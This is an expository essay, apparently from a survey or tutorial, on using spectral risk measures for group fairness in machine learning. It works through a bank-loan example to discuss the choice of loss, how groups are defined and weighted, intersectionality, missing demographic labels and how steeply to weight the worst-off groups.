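Other fairness criteria are sensitive to the difference. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of group, which here means equal approval rates. Equalised odds requires independence among people with the same true outcome, so both false-negative and false-positive rates must match across groups. Equality of opportunity requires only the false-negative rates to match, and predictive equality only the false-positive rates. The bank's model violates all four criteria, which Bian and You (2025) define formally in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*.

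A spectral measure can also penalise a model that satisfies equalised odds, which requires both groups to have the same false-negative and false-positive rates. If those rates were 4% and 16%, but 80% of one group would repay and only 20% of the other, the groups' overall error rates would be 6.4% and 13.6%, and the measure would penalise that gap.

### Losses that follow other criteria

A different loss can bring the method closer to these criteria. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) notes that many standard fairness metrics are group averages of some suitably chosen loss. For equality of opportunity, the developer averages the zero-one loss only over people whose true outcome is positive:

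L_s(f) = E[ ℓ(Y, f(X)) | S = s, Y = 1 ]

In the example these losses are 0.04 and 0.16, and the spectrum 2q gives 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.13. Williamson and Menon attribute this conditional version of perfect fairness to Michele Donini and colleagues, who use one loss for overall performance and another for the disparity. A spectral measure takes its average and its deviation from the same loss, so conditioning on Y = 1 removes the bank's bad loans from both, and a model that approved everybody would reduce the measure to zero.

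For equalised odds, one can apply the spectral measure separately to people who would repay and people who would not, then average the two results by population share. The bank's model scores 0.13 on each part, so its average is also 0.13. A model with a false-negative rate of 4% and a false-positive rate of 16% in both groups makes the same number of mistakes but scores 0.10. This approach follows what Maity and colleagues call conditional risk parity, which requires groups to have equal losses among people who share another attribute, such as the true outcome.

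Demographic parity corresponds to a loss of 1 for every refusal, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Approving everybody again gives the lowest value, so the developer has to add the bank's own loss to the objective. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) likewise uses separate losses for the decision-maker and for the cost of refusals. The second loss can count all refusals or only the mistaken ones. Group 2 is worse off either way in the example, with 0.56 against 0.44 for all refusals and 0.08 against 0.02 for mistaken ones. Adding the full spectral measure of the second loss is safer than adding only its deviation, because making the better-off group worse off would reduce the deviation.

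The right loss depends on what the system is for. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) illustrates this with insurance. On one view of fairness, people with the same expected damages should pay the same premium. Demographic parity is then the wrong criterion, because equal average premiums would make a lower-risk group pay more relative to its risk than a higher-risk group. Requiring equal average premiums across groups among people with the same actual outcomes would also be wrong.

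### When training uses a substitute loss

Developers rarely train on the zero-one loss directly. A small change in a model's parameters usually changes no decisions, so the error rate stays flat and gives the training algorithm no direction to follow. They use a smoother surrogate instead. With outcomes coded as y = +1 or −1 and a score f whose sign decides the prediction, the squared hinge loss is:

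ℓ(y, f) = max(0, 1 − y·f)²

Under the squared hinge loss, a confidently correct score has a loss of 0, a narrowly wrong one with y·f = −0.5 has a loss of 2.25, and a badly wrong one with y·f = −2 has a loss of 9. If 10% of one group's scores are badly wrong, 40% of another's are narrowly wrong, and all the other scores are confidently correct, both groups have an average loss of 0.9, but their error rates are 10% and 40%.

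*Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) shows that the surrogate gap in approval rates can be too small or too large. It is 0 in one example data set where the real gap is 0.25, and 0.5 in another where the real gap is 0. A limit on the surrogate gap could therefore allow an unfair classifier and rule out a fair one.

The mismatch tends to be larger for surrogates that grow without bound, like the squared hinge, according to *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). Bounded surrogates such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, limit the mismatch, but it can still be too large. In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025), models trained with an unscaled sigmoid were far from the intended limit on disparate impact, which concerns approval rates. With a scaling factor of 50, the intended and actual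 levels matched closely. However, the sigmoid is not convex, so using it gives up convex training, one of the main attractions of Williamson and Menon's method.

These three papers studied limits on approval rates rather than spectral objectives, but the mismatch has the same cause. Williamson and Menon trained with the squared hinge loss and acknowledge that their method explicitly reduces disparity only in that loss. A developer who wants to claim equal error rates has to calculate each group's error rate from the final decisions.

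### Groups that are harder to predict

Even with the right loss function, groups that are treated equally can have different losses, because some groups' outcomes are harder to predict. Suppose two groups of equal size have lowest achievable losses of 0.35 and 0.05, and a developer must choose between Models C and D.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of Group 1 (lowest achievable 0.35) | 0.36 | 0.35 |
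| Loss of Group 2 (lowest achievable 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Average loss | 0.205 | 0.225 |
| Spectral measure, w(q) = 2q | 0.2825 | 0.2875 |
| Worst-group loss | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Worst-group excess loss | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Minimising the worst-group loss selects Model D, which lowers Group 1's loss by 0.01 but doubles Group 2's. Group 1 does gain, so this isn't levelling down, but the gain is too small to justify the increase in Group 2's loss. Less extreme spectral measures are less likely to make this choice. A spectral measure selects Model D only if it gives Group 1 more than five sixths of the total weight, which CVaR does at any level above 0.4 but the spectrum 2q does not.

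One fix is to apply the measure to each group's excess loss, or regret, L_s − L*_s, where L*_s is the lowest loss achievable for that group. Model C's excess losses are 0.01 and 0, and Model D's are 0 and 0.05, so every spectral measure of the excess favours C. Subtracting L*_s doesn't change how the ordinary average ranks models, because it lowers every model's average by the same amount. With any other spectrum, the subtraction can change which group counts as worst off.

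In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) proposed minimising the worst-case regret across possible test populations. In their example, a model must use either 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate of the mean for both of two populations. Every value in the first population is 0.1. In the second, values are 0 or 1 with equal chance, so even the true mean of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25.

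| Estimate | Loss, first population | Loss, second population | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the worst-case loss selects 0.6, which helps the noisy population slightly but is far off for the other, whereas minimising the worst-case regret selects 0.3. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) applies the same regret criterion to subgroups and aims to generalise to subgroups not in the data.

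In real data, outcomes are often easier to predict for some groups than for others. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, predicted the incomes of full-time workers from US census survey data, using one feature at a time and comparing two groups by sex or race in each of the 50 states. For each group, they measured how much the best model improved on a simple baseline. The two groups' potential improvements were within about 25% of each other in only 27% of the 400 comparisons, and differed by more than a factor of two in 26%.

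Regret can also be a problem when a model can improve predictions much more for one group than for another. In North Dakota, age was about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the worst-case regret gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but white workers −74%, meaning that the model predicted white workers' incomes worse than the baseline did. Han, Banerjee and Sun instead maximise the smallest share of the possible improvement that any group receives, which gave both groups 57%. A developer could also apply a spectral measure to the share each group misses. However, this share becomes unstable when little improvement is possible, and Han, Banerjee and Sun's guarantee for finite samples weakens as the smallest possible improvement shrinks.

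Subtracting the best loss can also hide a serious difference. Agarwal and Zhang describe a case with two populations, in which one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 and another has losses of 0.5 + ε and 0.4, where ε is tiny. The lowest achievable losses are 0 and 0.4, so the first model's regrets are 0.5 and 0.5, and the second's are 0.5 + ε and 0. Minimising the worst-case regret selects the first model, although the second is far better for the second population and almost as good for the first. Agarwal and Zhang consider the worst-case loss arguably the better criterion here. If the populations were equal in size, a spectral measure of the regrets with spectrum 2q would also select the second model, whose value would be about 0.375, compared with 0.5 for the first.

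### What the lowest achievable loss costs and conceals

Nobody knows a group's lowest achievable loss in advance. According to *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024), Agarwal and Zhang's procedure estimates it by fitting a separate model to each group and using that model's loss. Errors in these estimates bias the training steps, but Zhang, Bai and colleagues prove in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) that they can control this bias in convex problems. Errors that differ between groups can affect which model is chosen, while an error common to all groups doesn't, because a spectral measure is translation invariant.

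Small groups are especially prone to such errors. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, trained models to minimise the worst-group excess loss across groups of patients who had undergone different medical tests. Subtracting too high an estimate understates a group's excess loss, so they lowered each estimate by a margin for uncertainty. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, the margin cut the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027, leaving very little to subtract. In an experiment that gave each of four hospitals a separate set of features, their method had a higher worst-group excess loss (0.219) than the alternatives (0.178 to 0.201), and they name the unreliable estimates as a likely reason. On a US health survey of 17,005 adults, with features divided to make the groups differ in difficulty, it had a lower worst-group excess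 loss (0.278) than the alternatives that combine information across groups (0.299 to 0.373). The method has other components too, so neither result can be attributed to the use of excess loss alone.

The second drawback is ethical. The lowest achievable loss depends on the existing data and the chosen class of models. Konti and colleagues prove that, for the same population, having more tests on record can never raise this loss, provided the model can ignore the extra tests. A group whose doctors ordered fewer tests may therefore have a high lowest achievable loss because of past neglect, and subtracting that loss treats the effect of the neglect as unavoidable.

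In the example of Models C and D, losses of 0.35 and 0.05 count as perfectly fair once both groups have an excess loss of zero. That may be reasonable if the difference comes from chance events that no one could predict. But if it exists because an institution never collected useful information about Group 1, the right response may be to collect that information, and an excess loss of zero gives no reason to do so. A developer who trains on excess losses should still report the original losses.

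### Biased labels

Both the original loss and the excess loss compare predictions with recorded outcomes, which may themselves be unfair. For example, a group might have 1,000 job applicants, 500 of whom would do the job well. Past assessors rated 200 of these 500 as unsuitable, and a developer uses their ratings as the true outcomes. A model that copies the assessors then has a measured loss of 0, although it turns away 40% of the suitable applicants, while a model that judges everyone correctly has a measured loss of 0.20.

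A spectral measure can make this worse. If the group's loss of 0.20 under the correct model is the highest of any group, the measure gives the group extra weight, and training pushes harder towards the assessors' mistakes. Under the biased model, the group appears to be the best off and gets the lowest per-person weight. Changing the spectrum can't correct this, because the error is in the group loss.

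Missing records can also make a group's loss look too low. Suppose the assessors rated everyone correctly, but half of the suitable applicants' records disappeared, leaving 250 suitable and 500 unsuitable applicants. If a model is wrong about 20% of the suitable and 5% of the unsuitable, its true error rate is 12.5%, but its error rate on the remaining records is 10%. Maity and colleagues call this under-representation bias. If the records disappeared at random, comparing losses within each true outcome helps because the rates of 20% and 5% stay the same, but it does not help with the assessors' false ratings.

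Maity and colleagues also asked whether equalising group losses on unrepresentative training data improves a model's results in the population where it is used. With two groups, equalising can raise or lower the overall loss in that population, depending on the share of the majority group. It can do harm even when the best model for that population satisfies the fairness requirement. Their analysis concerns strict equality rather than spectral measures, but any training objective that relies on biased records carries the same risk.

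### Whether a loss can capture the harm

Some critics object more broadly that fairness depends on how people and institutions use a system, which no formula applied to its predictions can capture. Laura Summers, who works on design and technology, writes that fairness is "not a state of the world, it's an experience of it." She criticises developers who install a library of fairness metrics and consider the job done. Bian and You are more moderate. They want better fairness measures, but argue that mathematically consistent ones will not solve real problems if their designers ignore what the measures mean in society.

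Fröhlich and Williamson answer part of this objection in a footnote. They describe their approach as one of several ways to formalize fairness, and say it requires a loss that expresses the aspects relevant to fairness. This demands more than Williamson and Menon's earlier advice that the loss should ideally capture everything about the problem except fairness. The bank example supports the later view. The error rate may be a sensible summary of the model's accuracy, but it leaves out the difference between refusing a good applicant and approving a bad one, which is where the two groups' treatment differs.

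The reply works for harms that someone can attribute to a decision about a person. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, for instance, the cost of a rejection can depend on the person's features and group, so the loss could be higher for people with no other source of credit. The reply does not work for harms that vary independently of the prediction and the outcome, such as a humiliating application process or having no way to appeal. A loss defined on a model's predictions also cannot settle whether the bank should use a model at all.

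When a loss can express the harm, much of the ethical judgement lies in choosing its values. If a mistaken refusal counts as a loss of 3 and a bad loan as a loss of 1, the bank's group losses are 0.14 for Group 1 and 0.26 for Group 2, so the spectral measure gives Group 2 the extra weight. If the two values are swapped, the group losses also swap, and Group 1 gets the extra weight.

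## Choosing the groups and their weights, and what is hidden inside them

After choosing the loss, the developer has to decide whose losses to average together and how much each average should count. Either decision can change which model ranks first, even though the models' predictions stay the same.

### What averaging within a group removes

Treating the members of a group as fungible means applying the risk measure R to E[Z | S], the average loss in a randomly chosen person's group, instead of to Z, that person's own loss. A group in which everyone has a loss of 0.2 therefore contributes the same amount as a group of equal size in which a fifth of the members have a loss of 1 and the rest have none.

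This averaging can lower a spectral measure or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. The reason is easiest to see with CVaR, which is the highest average loss one can get by picking a share 1 − α of the population. At group level, the tail holds the worst-off groups and perhaps part of one more. If the people in that part are a representative sample of their group, the average of the individual losses in the tail equals the group-level CVaR. The individual-level CVaR is the highest average over any selection of that size, so it must be at least as high. Every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs, and none falls below the mean, so:

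E(Z) ≤ R(E[Z | S]) ≤ R(Z)

In finance, the second inequality is called dilatation monotonicity. Rahsepar and Xanthos (2020), in *On the extension property of dilatation monotone risk measures*, prove it for all law-invariant measures that satisfy a weak form of convexity and a continuity condition. The idea is to shuffle the losses within each group. Shuffling does not change the distribution of losses, so R stays the same. Averaging over many different shuffles gives every member the group's average loss, and convexity ensures that R is no higher for this average than for the shuffles.

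By the same reasoning, splitting a group never lowers the measure, because the group's loss is the average of its subgroups' losses. Rahsepar and Xanthos also show that dividing the population into finitely many groups can bring the measure as close as desired to its individual-level value, but never above it.

For Models A and B, the spectrum w(q) = 2q gives these values under different divisions of the same population:

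| Division of the population | Model A | Model B | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in one group | 0.142 | 0.1465 | A |
| Groups 1 and 4 merged | 0.1528 | 0.1520 | B |
| Groups 3 and 4 merged | 0.1696 | 0.1567 | B |
| Four separate groups | 0.1711 | 0.1571 | B |
| Every person separate (zero-one loss) | 0.264 | 0.272 | A |

Merging Group 4 with Group 3, the next worst off, makes little difference. Merging it with the large, well-off Group 1 almost eliminates Model B's advantage, because Group 4's 200 mistakes under Model A are then averaged over 5,500 people.

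### When every person is a separate group

Model A also does better in the last row of the table, where there is no averaging. With the zero-one loss, this measure depends only on the overall error rate, so it makes no difference whether Group 4 has 200 of the mistakes or 110. If Model A's 1,420 mistakes were spread evenly over the population, every group would have an error rate of 14.2% and the group-level measure would fall from 0.171 to 0.142, but the individual-level measure would still be 0.264.

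Splitting people into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong is enough to reach the individual-level value here. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) use this division in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* to explain that nobody can insist on fairness for every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the people it misclassifies.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove a similar result for objectives that reweight individual training examples in the least favourable way, within a limit on how far the reweighted data may depart from the original. With the zero-one loss, such an objective ranks classifiers exactly as their overall error rates do, except that classifiers tie once the objective reaches its maximum of 1. Training with a smoother surrogate doesn't solve the problem.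 In the convex case, they show that the solution also solves an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss, which mainly makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers. They propose restricting how the weights may vary, and averaging within groups is one such restriction.

A developer can accidentally apply the risk measure to individuals instead of groups. Williamson and Menon allow the group variable to be a continuous quantity such as income. If no two people in the sample have exactly the same income, each person forms a separate group, and the objective becomes the individual-level one. To measure disparity between richer and poorer people, the developer has to use income brackets or smooth the losses over similar incomes.

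### Intersecting groups

Most people belong to several groups that matter, and a model can look fair on each attribute separately while treating some combinations badly. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. In their example, a classifier gives a positive result only to black men and white women, so men and women have equal rates of positive results, and so do black and white people. The same can happen with losses. Suppose the four combinations below are equally large:

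| | Black | White | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Women | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With w(q) = 2q, the measure is 0.20 whether the groups are the two sexes or the two races. For the four intersections of sex and race, it is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.25. Combining the separate results for sex and race would not reveal the disparity between the intersections, since both results equal the mean.

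Such a pattern can arise without anyone intending it. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard training methods to real data. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of commercial image classifiers by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, in which the disparities for combinations of gender and skin tone were larger than the sum of the separate disparities.

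By the inequality for finer divisions, the value on the intersections is an upper limit for the value on each attribute alone. The mean is the same in every case, so the deviation on the intersections is also an upper limit for the deviation on each attribute. A developer who achieves a low deviation across all the intersections has therefore also achieved one for sex and for race.

Williamson and Menon suggest handling several attributes by treating every combination of values as a group. In their example, each combination's weight is the product of its attributes' weights. If those weights are population shares, the product equals the combination's real share only when the attributes are independent. Suppose half the population are women and 10% are over 75, but two thirds of the over-75s are women. The product gives women over 75 a share of 5%, but their real share is 6.7%. Counting the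 members of each combination avoids this error.

The harder problem is the number of combinations, which is 2^q for q yes-or-no attributes. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups for a European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, before including age. A data set of 10,000 people would have fewer than four per group on average. Groups that small are already close to individuals, and chance errors dominate their estimated losses, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) stresses.

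*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) protects only the combinations with enough data. Since this could leave a gap between men and women as a whole, for example, it also protects the groups defined by each single attribute. Its method equalises the distribution of predictions and can handle overlapping groups. For a spectral measure, each person must be in exactly one group, so a developer copying this approach would have to calculate the measure separately for each division of the population, then minimise the largest result. The alternative is to merge small combinations into larger groups, but this can hide the people the developer is worried about, as merging Groups 1 and 4 did.

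Another approach is to search for the combination that a model treats worst. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple kinds of subgroup, but standard learning methods worked as a substitute in their experiments with 18 protected attributes. Němeček and colleagues use an exact optimisation method. Whenever the solver finds a candidate classifier, they look for the subgroup it treats most unfairly and add a constraint for that subgroup if the violation is too large. Often fewer than ten constraints are enough. Both searches concern rates of positive results or false positives, but a developer could use one to decide which combinations to keep as their own groups in a spectral measure, as long as they confirm the choice on separate data.

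Regulation gives little guidance on choosing the groups or their weights. As Němeček and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act requires developers to detect and mitigate possible biases but leaves the definition of bias open.

### Population shares or equal weights

Once the groups are fixed, the developer has to decide how much of the line each one occupies. So far each has occupied its share of the population, which limits the influence of small groups because a group's weight can't exceed its share multiplied by w(1), the height of the spectrum at the worst-off end.

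Suppose 1% of the population has a group loss of 0.90 and everyone else has 0.10:

| Measure | Weight of the 1% group | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.01 | 0.108 |
| Spectral measure, w(q) = 2q | 0.0199 | 0.116 |
| CVaR at level 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| CVaR at level 0.99 | 1 | 0.90 |

A model that is wrong about nine tenths of a small group therefore scores almost as well under the spectrum 2q as under the ordinary average. Suppose the group has 100 members in a population of 10,000, and the model makes 90 mistakes about them. Under this spectrum, preventing 80 of those mistakes would justify at most about 160 extra mistakes among the other 9,900 people. CVaR reaches the group's error rate of 0.90 only at level 0.99, where it ignores everyone outside the group. Choosing a steeper spectrum is one way to protect small groups.

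Another way is to give every group an equal slice of the line, whatever its size. In the running example, each of the four groups would occupy a quarter. The plain average of the group losses would be 0.21 for Model A and 0.1675 for Model B, so B would rank first even without a spectral measure. With the spectrum 2q, the values would be 0.27 and 0.186. However, equal slices can give individuals very unequal weights. Under Model A and the spectrum 2q, a member of Group 4 would have a per-person weight of 8.75 and a member of Group 1 a weight of 0.125, a ratio of 70 to 1. With population shares, the ratio is about 4 to 1.

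Williamson and Menon use both schemes without noting the difference. Their objective for the whole population weights groups by their shares, but their finite-sample version divides by the number of groups, which weights them equally. The two generally agree only if the groups are the same size. A developer who implements the finite-sample formula as printed gets equal weights, perhaps unintentionally. Multiplying each group's term by its share, instead of dividing by the number of groups, restores the population version.

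They do discuss reweighting as a deliberate choice, and connect equal group weights with the economist John Harsanyi's principle of justice. Harsanyi asked which society an impartial observer would choose if they had an equal chance of being any person in it. This supports weighting groups by population share, because giving the observer an equal chance of belonging to each group would make them far more likely to be a particular member of a small group than of a large one. A better argument for equal weights is that a system should work for every community it serves, however small.

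Equal weighting also makes the result depend on how the developer draws the groups. If the developer splits Group 1 into two halves with the same loss of 0.10, there are five groups instead of four, and Model A's value under the spectrum 2q falls from 0.27 to 0.244, even though no predictions have changed. Williamson and Menon wanted convexity to prevent a finer division from lowering the measured risk, but it cannot do so when the split changes the groups' weights. If groups are weighted by population share, the same split has no effect.

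Researchers on intersectional fairness disagree about whether to weight groups by their share of the population. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's disparity by its share, so that small groups with unreliable estimates don't dominate. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the groups that most need protection. With a tolerance of 0.01, a classifier could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still pass. Himmelreich and colleagues propose a condition called minimal justice, which requires that worse-off people get at least as much weight as others. A spectral measure with population shares satisfies this condition for individuals, because the weight per person never falls as losses rise. But it still allows a large majority's small gain to outweigh a small group's large loss, as the example of the 1% group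 shows.

Taking the shares from the training data can also discourage data collection, because adding records about a badly served group makes the model look worse. If new records raised the 1% group's share of the data to 20% and the losses stayed the same, the measure with spectrum 2q would rise from 0.116 to 0.388. A developer who cared only about the score would therefore prefer not to collect those records. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that disadvantaged groups tend to be under-represented in data, so shares taken from the data may also be too small. Using the groups' known shares of the affected population removes both problems.

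Even accurate shares can be misleading if the system itself affects them. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studied services whose users leave when predictions are poor. In its simulation, two groups began with equal size and similar accuracy. Chance differences made one group slightly smaller, and retraining on average loss then favoured the larger group. After 500 rounds, almost no data came from the smaller group. A spectral measure that used current users' shares would give a departing group less and less weight, so it would be safer to use each group's share of the people the service is meant to reach.

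### When group labels are missing or off limits

All of these choices require the developer to know each person's group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, notes that group fairness measures need this information in both training and evaluation, and that many developers don't have it. They can infer a person's likely group from other data, with some errors.

The effect of these errors on a spectral measure depends on whether they are related to the loss. If they occur at random within each true group, every inferred group is a mixture of the true ones, and its loss is an average of theirs. By the same inequality as before, the measure is then too low or unchanged. For example, if two equal groups have losses of 0.10 and 0.30 and the developer assigns a fifth of each to the wrong group, the measured losses become 0.14 and 0.26, and the value under the spectrum 2q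 falls from 0.25 to 0.23. Errors related to the loss can bias the result in either direction. If a developer recognises speakers of a dialect only when their accent is strong, and the speech recogniser does worst on strong accents, the gap will look larger than it is.

Hashimoto and colleagues use no group labels. They minimise an individual-level risk measure that ignores losses below a threshold and gives extra weight to large losses above it. This protects unknown groups as long as they are not too small. CVaR offers a simple version of their guarantee. The individual-level CVaR at level 1 − p is the average loss among the share p of the population with the highest losses. No group that makes up at least that share can have a higher average loss, so a low CVaR means a low average loss for every such group.

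The guarantee is more useful when the bound is tight. Hashimoto and colleagues expect it to be tight when everyone in a group has the same loss, and loose when a group with a low average contains a few people with very high losses. It is especially loose for the zero-one loss. Under Model A, the individual CVaR at level 0.8 is 0.142/0.2 = 0.71, but the worst-off fifth, ranked by group average, has an average loss of only 0.25. At level 0.95 the individual CVaR is 1, the largest possible value, so it gives no useful bound on Group 4's loss of 0.40.

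Hashimoto and colleagues mainly tested their method on an autocomplete system trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand online workers copied out tweets with the system's help, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate what would happen as users left and the system was retrained. Compared with average-loss training, their method raised median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85. The figures for Standard American English fell slightly. This is encouraging evidence for a low-stakes service, but the departures and retraining were simulated, and the researchers call the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions. The people with high losses may not match the groups that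 have suffered discrimination, and corrupted data can look like data from a badly served minority.

Other methods try to learn the groups from the data. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers cases where developers have data on sensitive attributes such as race, but the law or an institution's policy forbids using them directly to predict outcomes. One part of the paper's neural network uses these attributes to give each person partial membership in several latent groups, which are not defined in advance. A separate model for each latent group predicts the outcome from the other features only, and the final prediction combines these models according to the person's membership in each group.

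Liu and colleagues train on a weighted sum of the average loss and the loss of the worst latent group, much like a spectral measure that mixes the mean with the worst case. A weight of 5% to 10% on the worst group worked well. On three real data sets, the method improved results for the worst-off among the demographic intersections they had kept out of training, while overall accuracy stayed competitive. But race can still influence a prediction through the assignment to groups, so the design may not satisfy a rule against any use of race. A spectral measure on known groups can avoid this problem because it needs the group labels only to calculate the training objective, so the finished model never has to receive them.

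*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) also learns groups and a separate classifier for each, but without demographic labels. It requires each group to do at least as well with its own classifier as with one trained on everybody or with another group's. A group with a high loss can meet this requirement if no available classifier serves it better, so the criterion is closer to using excess losses, as in the previous section, than to equalizing group losses.

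Learned groups may be good at revealing where a model fails, but they give no guarantee for demographic groups. The inequality between finer and coarser divisions applies only if each demographic group consists of whole learned groups, which a developer without demographic labels can't check. In the linear version of Liu and colleagues' method, the learned groups can also depend on where the algorithm starts.

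### Groups or individuals

All group-based methods face the objection that people, rather than groups, bear the losses. A person wrongly refused a loan gains nothing from the bank's accuracy about other people of the same sex and race. Supporters of individual fairness, an idea associated with the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, want similar people to receive similar treatment. A low spectral measure doesn't guarantee this. If the model can use group membership as an input, treating two otherwise identical applicants differently can even lower the measure.

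One reply is that an individual's loss is a poor guide to how a system treated that individual. Two loan applicants with the same features receive the same prediction, but if one repays and the other loses her job and defaults, one has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1. Averaging over many people removes most of this luck and leaves the systematic differences.

How errors are distributed across groups also matters morally. Model A's mistakes fall disproportionately on Group 4. If that group is an ethnic minority with a history of exclusion, this is worse than the same number of mistakes scattered at random. The individual-level measure is law-invariant across people, so it gives both cases the same value, and only a measure that uses the groups can distinguish them.

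On the practical side, Kearns and colleagues observe that anyone can check a group-based definition without making assumptions about the population, whereas individual definitions seem to require more assumptions. For example, someone has to specify which people count as similar, which Hashimoto and colleagues note is hard to do for real tasks.

These replies justify averaging out luck, but not systematic differences inside a group. If a diagnostic model regularly fails women over 75 and works well for younger women, treating all women as interchangeable hides the failure. In principle, the developer could average only over people with identical features, which would remove only luck. The resulting measure would lie between the group-level and individual-level values, as long as the features include the group. Few data sets contain enough people with identical features to estimate it, so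 Kearns and colleagues recommend a middle ground, a large collection of subgroups defined by combinations of protected attributes. On this view, a developer can provisionally treat the members of a group as interchangeable, but should stop doing so for any subgroup that is large enough to measure and turns out to have a different loss.

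## Choosing how much more the worst-off groups count

After choosing the loss and the groups, the developer has to choose the spectrum. Many spectra meet the three conditions on a spectrum's shape. Fröhlich and Williamson call this a personal choice and expect different designers to choose different spectra.

### The average and the worst case

The flattest spectrum gives the average loss, and the steepest gives the worst-group loss. Both founding papers link the average loss to Harsanyi and the worst-group loss to the philosopher John Rawls. Harsanyi's impartial observer could turn out to be anyone in the population. If every mistake does the same harm, this observer wants as few mistakes as possible and so prefers Model A. Someone who looks only at the worst-off group prefers Model B.

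Minimising the worst-group loss has the same mathematical form as Rawls's principle for judging inequalities, but his arguments for the principle do not automatically apply to it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he held that social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the least advantaged. He meant the principle for a society's main institutions, and only once equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity were in place. He measured advantage by what he called primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. An error rate is not a primary good, and the group with the highest loss need not be the least advantaged. A speech recogniser might do worst on the accent of a wealthy region. In a 1974 article, Rawls also wrote that his criterion was not meant for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients.

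### Families of spectra

Between the two ends, developers usually pick a family of curves with one or two adjustable numbers. CVaR has its level α, and its mixture with the mean also has a mixing share. Power spectra come in two kinds:

w(q) = γ·q^(γ−1), with γ above 1

w(q) = γ·(1 − q)^(γ−1), with γ between 0 and 1

With γ = 2, the first formula gives the spectrum 2q. The second has the distortion φ(t) = t^γ, so with γ = 0.5 the worst-off share t of the population gets a total weight of √t. An exponential spectrum is proportional to e^(−k(1−q)) and gets steeper as k rises. The spectrum w(q) = −ln(1 − q) is an equal mixture of the CVaRs at every level and has no parameter to adjust.

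The table shows the weight per person that each spectrum gives to the four groups of the running example, and the resulting value for Model A. The last column is Group 4's weight divided by Group 1's. This ratio is the largest number of extra mistakes in Group 1 that can be exchanged for preventing one mistake in Group 4 without worsening the measure's value.

| Spectrum | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Model A | Mistakes accepted |
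|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.142 | 1 |
| w(q) = 2q | 0.50 | 1.30 | 1.75 | 1.95 | 0.171 | 3.9 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.196 | 6 |
| Square root, φ(t) = √t | 0.59 | 0.87 | 1.49 | 4.47 | 0.200 | 7.6 |
| Logarithmic, w(q) = −ln(1 − q) | 0.31 | 1.08 | 2.15 | 4.00 | 0.205 | 13 |
| Exponential, k = 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 2.76 | 4.45 | 0.220 | 29 |
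| Power, w(q) = 5q⁴ | 0.06 | 0.99 | 2.97 | 4.52 | 0.224 | 72 |
| CVaR at 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.250 | no limit |
| Worst-group loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.400 | no limit |

Three of these spectra give Group 4 almost the same weight, about 4.5 per person, but they weight the best-off half of the population very differently. Preventing one mistake in Group 4 would justify fewer than 8 extra mistakes in Group 1 under the square-root spectrum, but 72 under the power spectrum 5q⁴. A developer who looks only at the weight of the worst-off group would miss this difference.

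The spectra also differ in how they treat very small groups. The spectrum 2q never gives anyone more than twice their ordinary weight, which limits a small group's influence. Under the square-root spectrum, weights can grow without limit as the worst-off group gets smaller. Each member gets 10 times their ordinary weight if the group is 1% of the population, and 100 times if it is 0.01%. If 1% of the population has a loss of 0.90 and everyone else has 0.10, the square-root spectrum gives 0.18, the same as CVaR at 0.9. Unlike CVaR, it never lowers anyone's weight below half their ordinary weight.

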